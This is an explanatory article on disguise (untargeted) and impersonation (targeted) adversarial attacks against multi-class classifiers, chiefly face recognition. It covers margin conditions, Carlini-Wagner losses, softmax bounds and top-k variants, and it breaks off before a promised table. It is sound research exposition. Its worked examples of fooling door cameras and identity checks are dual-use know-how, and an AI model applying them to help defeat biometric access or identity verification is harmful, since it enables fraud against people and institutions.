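# Disguise and impersonation attacks on classifiers with many classes

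## Two aims an attacker can have against a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the person in a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give it the wrong label. In a *disguise attack*, the attacker will accept any label except the true one, while in an *impersonation attack*, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, chosen in advance. The two aims are the same when the list has only two labels, but they are different problems when it has a thousand.

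### From an input to a label

Let K be the number of labels, or classes, on the list. For an input x the classifier computes K numbers z_1, …, z_K, one for each class. These are the scores, also called logits, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Most neural networks also turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

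The probabilities p_j are all positive and sum to 1. Scores of 4, 2 and 1, for example, become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores (for the first two classes here, it is exp(4 − 2), or about 7.4), so an attacker can work with score differences, or margins, instead of probabilities.

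With many classes, the most probable class can still have a very small probability. If one class out of 1,000 has a score of 3 and the other 999 have a score of 0, the first class wins with a probability of about 2 percent. Some systems therefore also require the winning probability to pass a threshold. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) note this option in *Accessorize to a Crime*, where they attack face-recognition networks that give an image the most probable name. Recognition is called closed-set when the system must always name someone on its list, and open-set when it may answer "no match".

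A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Sharif and colleagues used, is a list of 150,528 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The classifier divides this space into K decision regions, each holding all the inputs that get one label. On the border between two regions, the two highest scores are equal. Xiao, Stibor and Eckert proved in *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* that when every score is a linear function of the input, each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Deep networks also divide the space into regions, but the borders are curved and much harder to describe.

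### Changing the input

An attacker moves the point. The change, x′ − x, is the perturbation, and the attacker usually wants it small, so that a person looking at the altered image sees nothing odd. What counts as small depends on the measure. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, list the usual ones:

- the Euclidean distance (ℓ2), the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
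- the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1);
- the number of values that change at all (ℓ0);
- the largest change to any single value (ℓ∞).

The Euclidean distance and the largest change (ℓ∞) can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Take the image above, with each value on a scale from 0 to 255. Raising every value by 1 gives a Euclidean distance of about 388 and a largest change of 1, while changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives 255 on both measures. The first perturbation is therefore larger by Euclidean distance but much smaller by largest change. The Euclidean distance also grows with the number of pixels, so Li and colleagues note that people who compare images of different sizes often prefer ℓ∞. Another option is the mean squared error, which divides the squared Euclidean distance by the number of values.

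Attackers can also trade the size of a perturbation against the attack's success in two ways. In what Li and colleagues call a least-cost attack, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, and the experiment reports a distance. In a constrained attack, the attacker makes the strongest attack possible within a fixed limit on the perturbation, and the experiment reports a success rate. Some limits apply to the perturbation's location instead of its size. For example, Sharif and colleagues confined most of their changes to a pair of eyeglass frames covering about 6.5 percent of the image.

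How well an attacker can search for a perturbation depends on how much of the system the attacker can see. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, gives the current official definitions. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Such an attacker can compute exactly how each score responds to a change in each pixel. Few real attackers know that much, but studying this setting tests a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system but may be able to send it inputs and read the answers. The answers can include the scores (a score-based attack) or only the final label (a decision-based attack). Gray-box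 attacks fall between white-box and black-box.

A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and try the result on the real system. If the attack works there too, researchers say it transfers. Black-box attackers usually know something about the real system. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that an attacker who knows what a system is for also knows roughly what data its makers trained it on.

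### Who wants which label

Suppose a camera at the door of an office building runs a closed-set classifier with the names of 1,000 employees. One of them, Ines, walks up wearing something that alters her image. If she wants to disguise herself, she succeeds when the system gives any of the other 999 names, but if she wants to impersonate her colleague Paul, she succeeds only when it gives his. If y is the true class (Ines) and t is the target class (Paul), disguise succeeds when the highest-scoring class is not y, and impersonation succeeds when that class is t.

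Because the system gives exactly one name, anyone who successfully impersonates Paul is also successfully disguised. But a disguise can succeed without impersonating Paul, as when the system identifies Ines as Olga.

The two aims also differ in who can pursue them. Ines can disguise herself only from a system trained to recognise her. Sharif and colleagues had to test disguises on people their networks had been trained to recognise, because a closed-set system misidentifies everyone else anyway. An impersonator can be someone the system was never trained to recognise, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen laptop that uses face recognition.

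A person on a police watchlist may want a disguise, and so may a shopper who dislikes being tracked by face recognition in stores. Sharif and colleagues mention both malicious users and those who only want privacy, and add that an inconspicuous disguise gives its wearer deniability, because the failure to recognise her could be an ordinary error. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a recent example of work on the privacy side, treats easier access to such attacks as a goal, since existing physical attacks often need special equipment or fresh computation for each identity. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) counts both disguise and impersonation as fraud, which seems too harsh for the shopper.

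Impersonation is more often a way to gain access. Besides the laptop example, Sharif and colleagues imagine someone confusing the police by making cameras in distant cities "detect" the same person at once. Fraud against identity checks is already common. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state workforce agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wearing various wigs got fake driver's licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These people needed the system to accept a claimed identity, so going unrecognised would not have helped them.

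Xiao and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve faces, a classifier that sorts email into sports, politics, lifestyle and spam. Someone advertising medicines can get past the filter with any label except "spam", but would do better with "lifestyle" than "politics" because lifestyle readers are more likely to buy.

Some aims fall between these two. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) defines an attack using two sets of people, those the altered face should match and those it should not. Disguise puts one person in the second set and leaves the first empty, while impersonation does the reverse. An attacker can also put many people in the first set, and a face that matches all of them is known as a master face. Li and colleagues mention a stricter form of disguise, in which the true label must drop out of the top k answers. This would matter to Ines if a guard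 looked through the system's five best guesses.

### Why the distinction begins at three classes

With two labels there is only one wrong answer. If an email is spam, an attacker who wants any label but "spam" and an attacker who specifically wants "not spam" are seeking the same result. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) explains that with two classes, lowering one probability is the same as raising the other. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, also treat the aims as equivalent for binary classifiers. With three or more classes the aims differ, because lowering the probability of the true class doesn't determine which of the others gains.

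Much of the early research considered only two classes. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when studies of spam filters showed that changing a few well-chosen words in a message could fool a linear classifier without making the message much harder to read. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) limited their influential taxonomy to two classes, harmful and benign. They knew of exceptions (the spam filter in their own experiments had a third label, "unsure") but left more classes for later work, saying the extension was not straightforward.

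Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that "misclassified" has no single meaning when there are several wrong classes. They therefore added a property called *error specificity* to the description of an attack. An attack is error-generic if any wrong class will do and error-specific if the attacker wants a particular one. Their experiments involved tampering with training data, but the definition applies equally well to altered inputs, and Biggio and Roli use it for both.

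### The vocabulary

By then other communities had words of their own for the same two aims, and most of these words are still in use.

| Literature | Disguise attack | Impersonation attack |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) | untargeted | targeted |
| Security of machine learning (Muñoz-González and colleagues; Biggio and Roli) | error-generic | error-specific |
| Cybersecurity (*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*) | label-indiscriminate | label-targeted |
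| Face recognition (Sharif and colleagues) | dodging | impersonation |
| Face verification (*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*) | obfuscation | impersonation |

*Evasion* sometimes means disguise, as in evading recognition, but more often it covers every attack that alters an input after training, as opposed to poisoning, which corrupts the training itself. Vassilev and colleagues use the broad sense, so their taxonomy lists the ID.me frauds as evasion even though the fraudsters wanted a match. Kotyan (2023), in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning*, likewise calls any attack on a trained model's inputs "evasive". Yuan and colleagues use the word in a third sense, for getting something harmful classed as harmless.

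*Targeted* is a more confusing term, because its older meaning concerns the classifier's input rather than its output. Barreno and colleagues called an attack targeted if it aimed at one particular input, such as one message that had to get through, and indiscriminate if it aimed at a broad class of inputs. They needed no term for the attacker's desired output, because with two classes only one wrong output was possible. Biggio and Roli chose "error-specific" to avoid confusion between the two meanings. Ines's disguise is targeted in the older sense, because only her own face matters to her, but untargeted in the newer sense, because any wrong name will do. *Divided We Fall* (2025) still defines targeted attacks by their inputs, and the NIST taxonomy contains both meanings, since its "targeted poisoning" is aimed at a few chosen samples while its targeted evasion is aimed at a chosen class.

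In ordinary English, *disguise* covers both aims, since a false beard can help a man hide who he is or imitate someone else. Sharif and colleagues write of an adversary who tries to "disguise her face" so that a phone accepts her as its authorised user, which is impersonation. Xiao and colleagues call any input that has crossed into another class a "disguised instance", even when the attacker chose the class. In biometrics, *Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild* (2018) defines intentional disguise as hiding one's own identity or taking on someone else's. In the narrow sense, the term "disguise attack" covers only hiding.

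## The two aims written as conditions on score margins

The class with the highest score determines whether an attack has worked, but not how close it came to failing. If an altered image of Ines scores 5.01 for Olga and 5.00 for Ines, the system identifies her as Olga, but slightly different lighting could restore the correct answer. Attackers therefore often want the highest score to lead by some minimum margin, called the confidence parameter κ (kappa), which is zero or positive and has the same units as the scores.

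### The two conditions

Let z_1, …, z_K be the scores of the altered input x′, y the true class and t the target class, with t different from y. A disguise succeeds with confidence κ when the best wrong score exceeds the true class's score by at least κ:

max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y ≥ κ

An impersonation of t succeeds with confidence κ when the target's score exceeds the best of all the other scores by at least κ:

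z_t − max_{j≠t} z_j ≥ κ

The left-hand sides are the disguise margin and the impersonation margin. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) obtains both from one function, the score of a class k minus the highest score among the other classes. For a disguise, the attacker sets k to the true class and minimizes this function. For an impersonation, the attacker sets k to the target class and maximizes it. The paper's algorithm, which was run against a humanoid robot's vision system, switches between the two aims by changing one sign. The robot's classifier picked the class with the highest linear score without converting the scores to probabilities, so the margins don't depend on softmax.

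Other papers write the same conditions with different signs. *Square Attack* (2019) reverses the signs of the two margins because its algorithm minimises. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) adds an offset ε to both constraints, which equals −κ in the notation used here.

When κ is 0, the conditions depend only on which label the classifier outputs, except when scores tie. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) counts a tie between the true class and a wrong one as an error, which agrees with the "≥" in the disguise condition. If all the scores are equal, the impersonation condition holds for every target at once. Any κ above 0 rules this out.

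A smaller example has only four people in the office: Ines, Paul, Olga and Tomas. Ines tries three pairs of printed glasses, hoping to pass as Paul with κ = 2.

| Input | Ines (y) | Paul (t) | Olga | Tomas | Disguise margin | Margin for impersonating Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glasses | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −3 | −4 |
| Glasses A | 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Glasses B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
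| Glasses C | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Glasses A meet the first condition, disguise, by more than the required margin, but they fail the second because the system identifies her as Olga rather than Paul. With glasses B, the system identifies her as Paul, but by a margin of only 1, which would be enough at κ = 0 but is too small at κ = 2. Glasses C meet both conditions.

### One inequality or all of them

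Each condition can be written using K − 1 simpler inequalities. A disguise requires *at least one* wrong class to outscore the true class by κ, so only one of the K − 1 inequalities z_j − z_y ≥ κ has to hold. An impersonation requires the target to outscore *every* other class by κ, so all K − 1 inequalities z_t − z_j ≥ κ have to hold at once. In the office with 1,000 employees, Ines is disguised if any of the other 999 scores exceeds hers by κ, but she passes as Paul only if his score exceeds all 999 others, including hers, by κ. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) gives a three-class example of disguise, in which the input keeps its correct label only while both wrong classes score lower than the true one. The inequalities are not independent, so counting them doesn't tell us how much harder impersonation is.

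A disguise at κ = 0 has to reach any one of the K − 1 decision regions that don't belong to y, while an impersonation has to reach a particular one of them. Melis and colleagues drew this for three classes. From the same starting point, their disguise attack moved into the nearest wrong region, and their impersonation attack moved into the chosen region, which was farther away.

The distance to a union of regions is the distance to the nearest region in it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, could therefore describe a disguise attack as a quicker but often less accurate way of attacking every target in turn and keeping the closest result.

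That description is exact only at κ = 0. A larger κ shrinks the area an impersonator can use, because points near any border of the target's region no longer count as successes. For a disguise, a larger κ excludes only points near the border with the true class. With glasses A, Olga's score is 3 above Ines's but only 0.5 above Paul's, so at κ = 2 Ines meets the condition for a disguise but doesn't impersonate anybody. An attacker who runs an impersonation attack with κ = 2 against each colleague, and keeps the one that changes the image least, may therefore change the image more than a disguise requires.

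In closed-set classification, the earlier rule that a successful impersonation is also a disguise holds at any κ. Suppose z_t exceeds every other score by at least κ. Since y and t are different classes, z_t − z_y ≥ κ. Because t is a wrong class, the highest wrong-class score is at least z_t. It therefore exceeds z_y by at least κ, which is the disguise condition.

The converse fails, as glasses A show. It holds only when K is 2, because then the best wrong score is z_t, the best rival of t is y, and the two conditions become the same inequality. The proof of the original implication assumes that the classifier always picks a single winner, so the implication can fail if the classifier uses an acceptance threshold.

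The smallest perturbation that disguises an input is therefore never larger than the smallest one that makes the input pass as a given target with the same κ. A search can still miss the smallest disguise, depending partly on the loss.

### The losses of Carlini and Wagner

To search for an altered input, an attacker needs a number that falls gradually as the attack gets closer to success. A label is no use for this because it changes abruptly at a border. Carlini and Wagner replaced the requirement "the label is t" with a function f that should be zero or negative exactly when the label is t. They then looked for the x′ that minimises

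‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where the first term is the squared Euclidean distance and the constant c sets how much weight success gets relative to distance. They tuned c by repeated trials, because a small c leaves the attack unfinished and a large one wastes distortion. Their loss for impersonation is

f(x′) = max( max_{j≠t} z_j − z_t, −κ )

They considered only impersonation, so they didn't write out the other version. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, a generalisation of the same attack, give the two together. The loss for disguise is

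f(x′) = max( z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j, −κ )

The first term inside each outer max is the margin with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss raises the margin. The second term, −κ, is a floor on the loss. Once the margin reaches κ, increasing it further doesn't lower the loss, so only shrinking the perturbation can lower the total. Without the floor, the search would keep adding distortion to increase the margin wherever c made that trade worthwhile.

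At κ = 2, the impersonation loss is 0.5 for glasses A, −1 for B and −2 for C. C's margin is 3, but the loss has a floor of −2, so a margin of 2 would give the same loss. The disguise loss is −2 for all three pairs, so an attacker who wanted only a disguise could stop increasing the margin and make the pattern on the glasses less conspicuous.

Each condition holds exactly when its loss equals −κ. Chen and colleagues describe κ as guaranteeing a gap between the two scores, which is slightly too strong. A search can end on an input whose margin is less than κ, and their algorithm counts an input as a success as soon as the target has the highest score. Carlini and Wagner write more cautiously that κ "encourages" a confident result. An attacker who needs the gap has to check for it at the end.

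At any given input, the disguise loss depends only on the scores of the true class and its strongest rival, and the impersonation loss depends only on those of the target and its strongest rival. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*, criticise such losses for ignoring how the perturbation changes the remaining scores. They also attack networks that have no separate output for each class. In one such design, each class has a codeword, and the network predicts the class whose codeword best fits the whole list of outputs. The margin conditions still apply there, but only to the scores obtained by comparing the outputs with each codeword, because individual raw outputs no longer correspond to individual classes.

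In a constrained attack, the attacker maximises the margin within a fixed limit on the perturbation, so there is no κ to choose. Biggio and Roli describe attacks of this kind, as do Melis and colleagues. In a least-cost attack like Carlini and Wagner's, the attacker fixes the margin and minimises the distance.

### What κ buys

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main experiments, then raised it from 0 to 40 to see whether more confident attacks transfer better. They trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on half of the data, altered digits to fool one network, and tested them on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100 percent at about κ = 20. When the second network had been trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to resist such attacks, the share reached 100 percent only at κ = 40.

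A margin of 20 makes the winning digit at least e^20, or about 485 million, times as probable as the runner-up, and puts its own probability within 2 × 10^-8 of 1. It is therefore hard to distinguish κ = 20 from κ = 40 by probabilities alone, although the difference mattered to the transfer experiment.

The same κ can also be much harder for an attacker to reach on one network than on another. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies every margin by 100 without changing any label. Defensive distillation has nearly this effect, because the network is trained with its scores divided by a constant, here 100, and then run without the division. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the ten scores and found that this sum averaged 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. A margin of 5 is therefore large on the first network but trivial on the second. Comparing attacks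 on two networks "at κ = 5" means little unless their scores have similar ranges.

### From margins to probabilities

Many systems report or check probabilities, so it helps to know what a margin guarantees about them. For a disguise, the answer doesn't depend on the number of classes. Let m be the best wrong class. The softmax denominator contains exp(z_y) and exp(z_m), plus other positive terms, and dropping those other terms can only make the fraction larger:

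p_y ≤ exp(z_y) / (exp(z_y) + exp(z_m)) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_m − z_y)) ≤ 1 / (1 + e^κ)

A successful disguise attack leaves the true class with at most half of the probability at κ = 0 and at most 0.7 percent at κ = 5, whether there are 3 classes or 3,000. The same limits apply to impersonation because, as proved earlier, any attack that meets the impersonation condition also meets the disguise condition.

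An impersonator usually cares about the probability of the target. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(z_t) gives

p_t = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j − z_t)) ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ))

because each of the K − 1 terms in the sum is at most e^(−κ). This floor falls as K grows. The earlier example of a class that leads 999 others by 3 and wins with about 2 percent sits exactly on it.

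Turning the formula round gives the margin that guarantees a chosen probability p:

κ = ln(K − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))

The first term is the extra margin needed when there are more classes, and it rises slowly, by about 2.3 each time K − 1 grows tenfold. The next table applies both formulas to 1,000 classes, the number in the ImageNet photograph collection often used in this research, and to the three face-recognition networks that Sharif and colleagues attacked, which could recognize 10, 143 and 2,622 people.

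| Number of classes K | Lowest possible p_t at κ = 5 | κ that guarantees p_t ≥ 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 3.9 |
| 143 | 0.51 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 8.6 |
| 2,622 | 0.05 | 9.6 |

The 0.85 figure is realistic. Sharif and colleagues found that rejecting any name with a probability below 0.85 gave a good balance between security and convenience in their 10-person network. For their 143-person network they settled on 0.90, which requires a κ of about 7.2. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) chose thresholds between 0.55 and 0.92 for four later networks. The guaranteed margins are 2.4 and 4.6 for the two 10-person networks, and 6.5 and 7.3 for the two 143-person networks. They note that an impersonator facing such a threshold has particular reason to maximise confidence in the target.

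These floors describe the worst case, in which all the rivals have the same score, κ lower than the target's. Real scores are more spread out. If one rival among 1,000 classes scores 5 less than the target and the other 998 score 10 less, the target's probability is 0.95, well above the floor of 0.13. If those 998 score so low that their contribution is negligible, it is above 0.99. An attacker can therefore often pass a threshold with a smaller margin than the table gives, but must check the probability itself to be sure.

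A disguise guarantees very little about the winning class's probability. The other wrong classes can all tie with the winner, so its probability can be as low as 1 / (K − 1 + e^(−κ)), about one in a thousand for 1,000 classes. Raising κ barely changes this minimum, because κ limits only the true class's score.

With more than two classes, the margin conditions cannot be replaced by conditions on whether a single probability is above or below half. A true class with less than half may still win, so that condition is too weak for disguise. Requiring the target to have more than half is too strict for impersonation, because the target can win with less. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The class with 0.4 wins, so there is no disguise if it is the true class, and impersonation has succeeded if it is the target. With two classes, the single-probability conditions are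 equivalent to the margin conditions, apart from ties.

Two published losses use one-half as a threshold in this way. Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for f, all supposed to be zero or negative exactly when the label is t. One of them reaches zero only when p_t is at least 0.5, so with more than two classes it counts some successful impersonations as failures. In 2019, Sharif and colleagues used the sum of all the wrong probabilities minus the true one for disguise, and the target's probability minus the sum of all the others for impersonation. Since probabilities add up to 1, these equal 1 − 2p_y and 2p_t − 1, which change sign at one-half. An attacker can use them to guide a search, but can't tell from their sign whether the label has changed.

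### Sets of acceptable labels

Some attackers would accept any of several labels. Suppose a laboratory door opens for 50 of the 1,000 employees, and Ines isn't one of them. To get in, she has to pass as one of those 50, but it doesn't have to be Paul.

Let S be the set of labels the attacker would accept, leaving out the true one. The attack succeeds with confidence κ when the best score inside S exceeds the best score outside it by at least κ:

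max_{j∈S} z_j − max_{j∉S} z_j ≥ κ

This is the impersonation condition when S contains only t, and the disguise condition when S contains every label except y, because z_y is then the only score to beat. For sets between these two extremes, at least one of the |S| acceptable labels must score higher than all K − |S| others, where |S| is the number of labels in S. For Ines at the laboratory door, at least one of 50 names must score higher than the other 950, which include her own.

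Adding labels to S never makes the attack harder. When a label moves into S, the best score inside S cannot fall and the best score outside cannot rise. The margin therefore never shrinks, and every input that succeeded with the smaller set still succeeds with the larger one. The proof that impersonation implies disguise is the special case in which S grows from one label to K − 1. Adding labels may not make the attack easier, though. If S already contains the label whose region is nearest to the input, adding labels with more distant regions does not reduce how far the input must move.

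With glasses A, accepting a second label turns a failed attack into a successful one. At κ = 2, Ines fails to impersonate either Paul, with a margin of −0.5, or Olga, with a margin of 0.5. But if Paul and Olga both have access to the laboratory, either label will do, and the attack succeeds because the margin for the set {Paul, Olga} is 5 − 2 = 3. This margin is larger because Paul's and Olga's scores no longer count against each other.

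The argument also helps interpret Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet experiments, which estimated the perturbation sizes needed for the easiest and hardest targets by trying 100 random targets per image instead of all the wrong classes. The smallest of the 100 perturbations is the one needed for an attack with 100 acceptable labels. If each search finds the smallest perturbation for its target, sampling can only make the estimate for disguise too high and the estimate for the hardest target too low, because the sample may omit the easiest or hardest target.

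The probability floor generalises too. The winning label in S has a probability of at least

1 / (|S| + (K − |S|)e^(−κ))

This lower bound applies to impersonation when there is one acceptable label, and to the winning label in a disguise when there are K − 1. With 50 acceptable labels out of 1,000 and κ = 5, it is about 0.018. Widening S therefore makes it easier to get an acceptable label but weakens the guarantee that any one label will pass a probability threshold.

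### Keeping the true label out of the top k

The stricter disguise, in which the true label drops out of the top k, matters for any system that returns several answers. Face++, the commercial face-recognition service that Sharif and colleagues attacked, returned the three most probable people. Search engines and image-labelling services also return ranked lists.

A top-k disguise requires the k-th highest *wrong* score to exceed z_y by at least κ. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same difference with probabilities in place of scores, and requires it to be above 0. A top-k disguise needs at least k of the K − 1 inequalities z_j − z_y ≥ κ to hold, and ordinary disguise is the case k = 1. When k = K − 1, the true class must come last.

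*TkML-AP* (2021) points out that a disguise that works for some k also works for every smaller k. It can fail for a larger k, because the true label may sit just beyond the k-th place. A larger k also lowers the upper bound on the true class's probability. If k wrong classes each score at least κ above the true class, p_y is at most 1 / (1 + k·e^κ), so a top-5 disguise leaves the true class at most a sixth of the probability even at κ = 0.

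Attacks built for k = 1 tend not to push the true class out of the top k when k is larger. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, observe that DeepFool, which moves the input towards the nearest border, usually only swaps the two highest classes, leaving the true one second. Moving towards one border can also take the input further from the next. Their method, kFool, starts from the k nearest borders and moves the input in the direction that most quickly reduces the sum of its distances to them. It repeats this step until the true class is out of the top k.

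Top-k disguise doesn't fit the scheme of acceptable labels directly, because its success depends on more than the winning label. Glasses B and C both make Paul the winner, but B put Ines third and C put her second. At κ = 2, glasses C impersonate Paul successfully but fail as a top-2 disguise, because Ines's score of 3 is higher than the second-highest score among the wrong labels, which is 2. Glasses A succeed as a top-2 disguise, with a margin of 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, but don't impersonate Paul. When k is 2 or more, achieving one aim therefore doesn't guarantee achieving the other.

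The scheme does fit if the answer is the whole list of k labels instead of the first one. A top-k disguise then succeeds with any list that leaves out y, while a top-k impersonation, as Reza and colleagues define it, succeeds only with one chosen set of k labels, in any order. With 1,000 classes and k = 5, about 8.2 trillion sets of five labels leave out the true one. The disguise requires at least 5 of 999 inequalities to hold. The impersonation requires each of the 5 chosen labels to beat each of the 995 others, so 4,975 inequalities must hold at once.

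## Why more classes make disguise easier and impersonation harder

Suppose the office hires Lena and adds her name to the door camera's classifier. If everyone else's scores stay the same, the new name may make it easier for Ines to disguise herself and harder for her to impersonate Paul, but it can't have the opposite effect on either. This is because the smallest change that disguises someone is the shortest path into any of the K − 1 wrong regions, as explained in the previous section, and a new class takes its region from the old ones.

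### Every existing region shrinks or stays the same

Adding Lena's score to the wrong scores can't lower their maximum, so the disguise margin can't fall. Impersonating Paul now also requires his score to exceed Lena's, so the impersonation margin can't rise.

The same holds for every possible input, so every altered image that disguised Ines before Lena was added still does, and no additional altered image passes as Paul. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the regions, the value of κ or the measure of distance, so it applies to deep networks as well as linear classifiers.

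Lena's region might even include Ines's unaltered photograph, and then the camera misidentifies Ines without any attack. An experiment that leaves out misclassified images can miss this effect. Suppose two images lie at distances of 1 and 10 from the nearest border, and adding a class puts the first image in the new class's region but doesn't change the second image's distance. The average distance among correctly classified images rises from 5.5 to 10, although neither image has become harder to disguise.

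### Exact distances for a linear classifier

In a linear classifier each score is z_j = w_j · x + b_j, where w_j is a list of weights, one for each input value, and b_j is a constant. The border between the true class y and a rival j is flat, and the shortest way to it is perpendicular, with length

(z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

The numerator is the true class's lead over the rival, and the denominator is how much of that lead the attacker can remove per unit of distance. The nearest class is therefore not always the one with the second-highest score. A rival that trails by 3 is 0.5 away if the weights differ by 6, while a rival that trails by 1 is 2 away if the weights differ by 0.5.

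The cost of disguise is the smallest of these K − 1 distances:

min_{j≠y} (z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

The formula is exact because a disguise needs only one other class to outscore the true class, even if a third class scores higher still. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) built their attack *DeepFool* on it. For a deep network, the algorithm treats the scores as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest border, recomputes the borders from there and repeats until the label changes. It lengthens the final perturbation by 2 percent to make sure it crosses the border. The method is greedy, so it may miss the smallest perturbation. If perturbations are measured by their largest single change (ℓ∞), the attacker instead divides by the sum of the absolute weight differences. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the same pairwise distance for networks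 that are exactly linear around each input.

Impersonation has no such simple formula, because the target's region lies behind K − 1 planes at once and its nearest point may be in a corner where several of them meet. The perturbation must have size at least (z_y − z_t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖ for the target to outscore the true class, but the minimum can be larger. Xiao and colleagues compute this minimum separately for each target class by finding the smallest perturbation that makes the target outscore every other class.

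An example with only two input values, u and v, shows both effects. Ines's unaltered image is at u = 0, v = 0. Her score is always 4, and Paul's is u. With just these two classes, the border between them is the line u = 4, so disguise and impersonation both require a change of 4.

If we add Olga, with a score of u + v + 3, she overtakes Ines where u + v reaches 1, only 1/√2 (about 0.71) from the starting point. The old route to Paul no longer works, because at u = 4, v = 0 Olga scores 7 while Ines and Paul each score 4. Paul outscores Olga only where v is below −3, so his region is now the corner where u is at least 4 and v is at most −3. The nearest point of that region, (4, −3), is at a distance of 5 from the starting point. If we also add Tomas, with a score of −u − 6, he overtakes Ines only at u = −10 and takes nothing from Paul.

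| Classes | Cost of disguise | Cost of impersonating Paul | Average cost over all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, Paul | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ines, Paul, Olga | 0.71 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Ines, Paul, Olga, Tomas | 0.71 | 5 | 5.2 |

The last column shows that adding a class can lower or raise the average difficulty of impersonation. Adding Olga makes Paul harder to impersonate, but the average falls because she is an easy target herself. Adding Tomas, a distant target, raises it. The shrinking argument applies only to targets that were already on the list, so we can't use it to predict how the average over all targets will change.

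The size of the effect also depends on how the attacker measures distance. If distance is the largest single change, impersonating Paul requires a distance of 4 both before and after Olga arrives, because u already has to move by 4 and also moving v by 3 doesn't increase the maximum. At the other extreme, a new class can make a target unreachable. A fifth employee with a score of u + 1 would outscore Paul on every input, so nobody could pass as him.

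### How much the number of classes matters for any classifier

The shrinking argument shows the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) quantify the effect by assuming that a generator makes each image from a list of d random numbers, called a latent vector. Each number is drawn from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The generator must be smooth, so that a small change in the latent vector makes only a small change in the image. If its Lipschitz constant is 1, two images are never farther apart than their latent vectors.

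Any classifier of these images also divides the latent space into K regions. The size of a region is the chance that a random latent vector falls in it. The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how small the neighborhood of a set of a given size can be. Let Φ(a) be the chance that a standard normal variable is below a. If a set has size Φ(a), the points in it or within a distance η of it have total size at least Φ(a + η). A half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane, reaches this minimum.

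To apply this to disguise, take one class and let the set be everything outside it. When the classes are equally common, the set's size is 1 − 1/K, which fixes a. At least Φ(a + η) of all points are in the set or within η of it. Subtracting the set itself leaves the points of the chosen class that lie within η of some other class, and their share is at least Φ(a + η) − Φ(a). Adding up all K classes gives

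share of points that a disguise can reach within η ≥ K · [Φ(a + η) − Φ(a)], where Φ(a) = 1 − 1/K

For 10 classes, a is 1.28 and Φ(2.28) is 0.9887, so at η = 1 the share is at least 10 × (0.9887 − 0.9), or 89 percent. This lower bound is 68 percent for 2 classes and 98 percent for 1,000.

The theorem doesn't cover a chosen target, but a short calculation from the same inequality gives a corresponding bound. If the set is the target's region, with size 1/K = Φ(−a), then the points in it or within η of it have a total size of at least Φ(η − a). This total includes points that already have the target label, so the last column of the next table excludes them for a fair comparison with disguise. The disguise column follows from the theorem, and the other two from this calculation.

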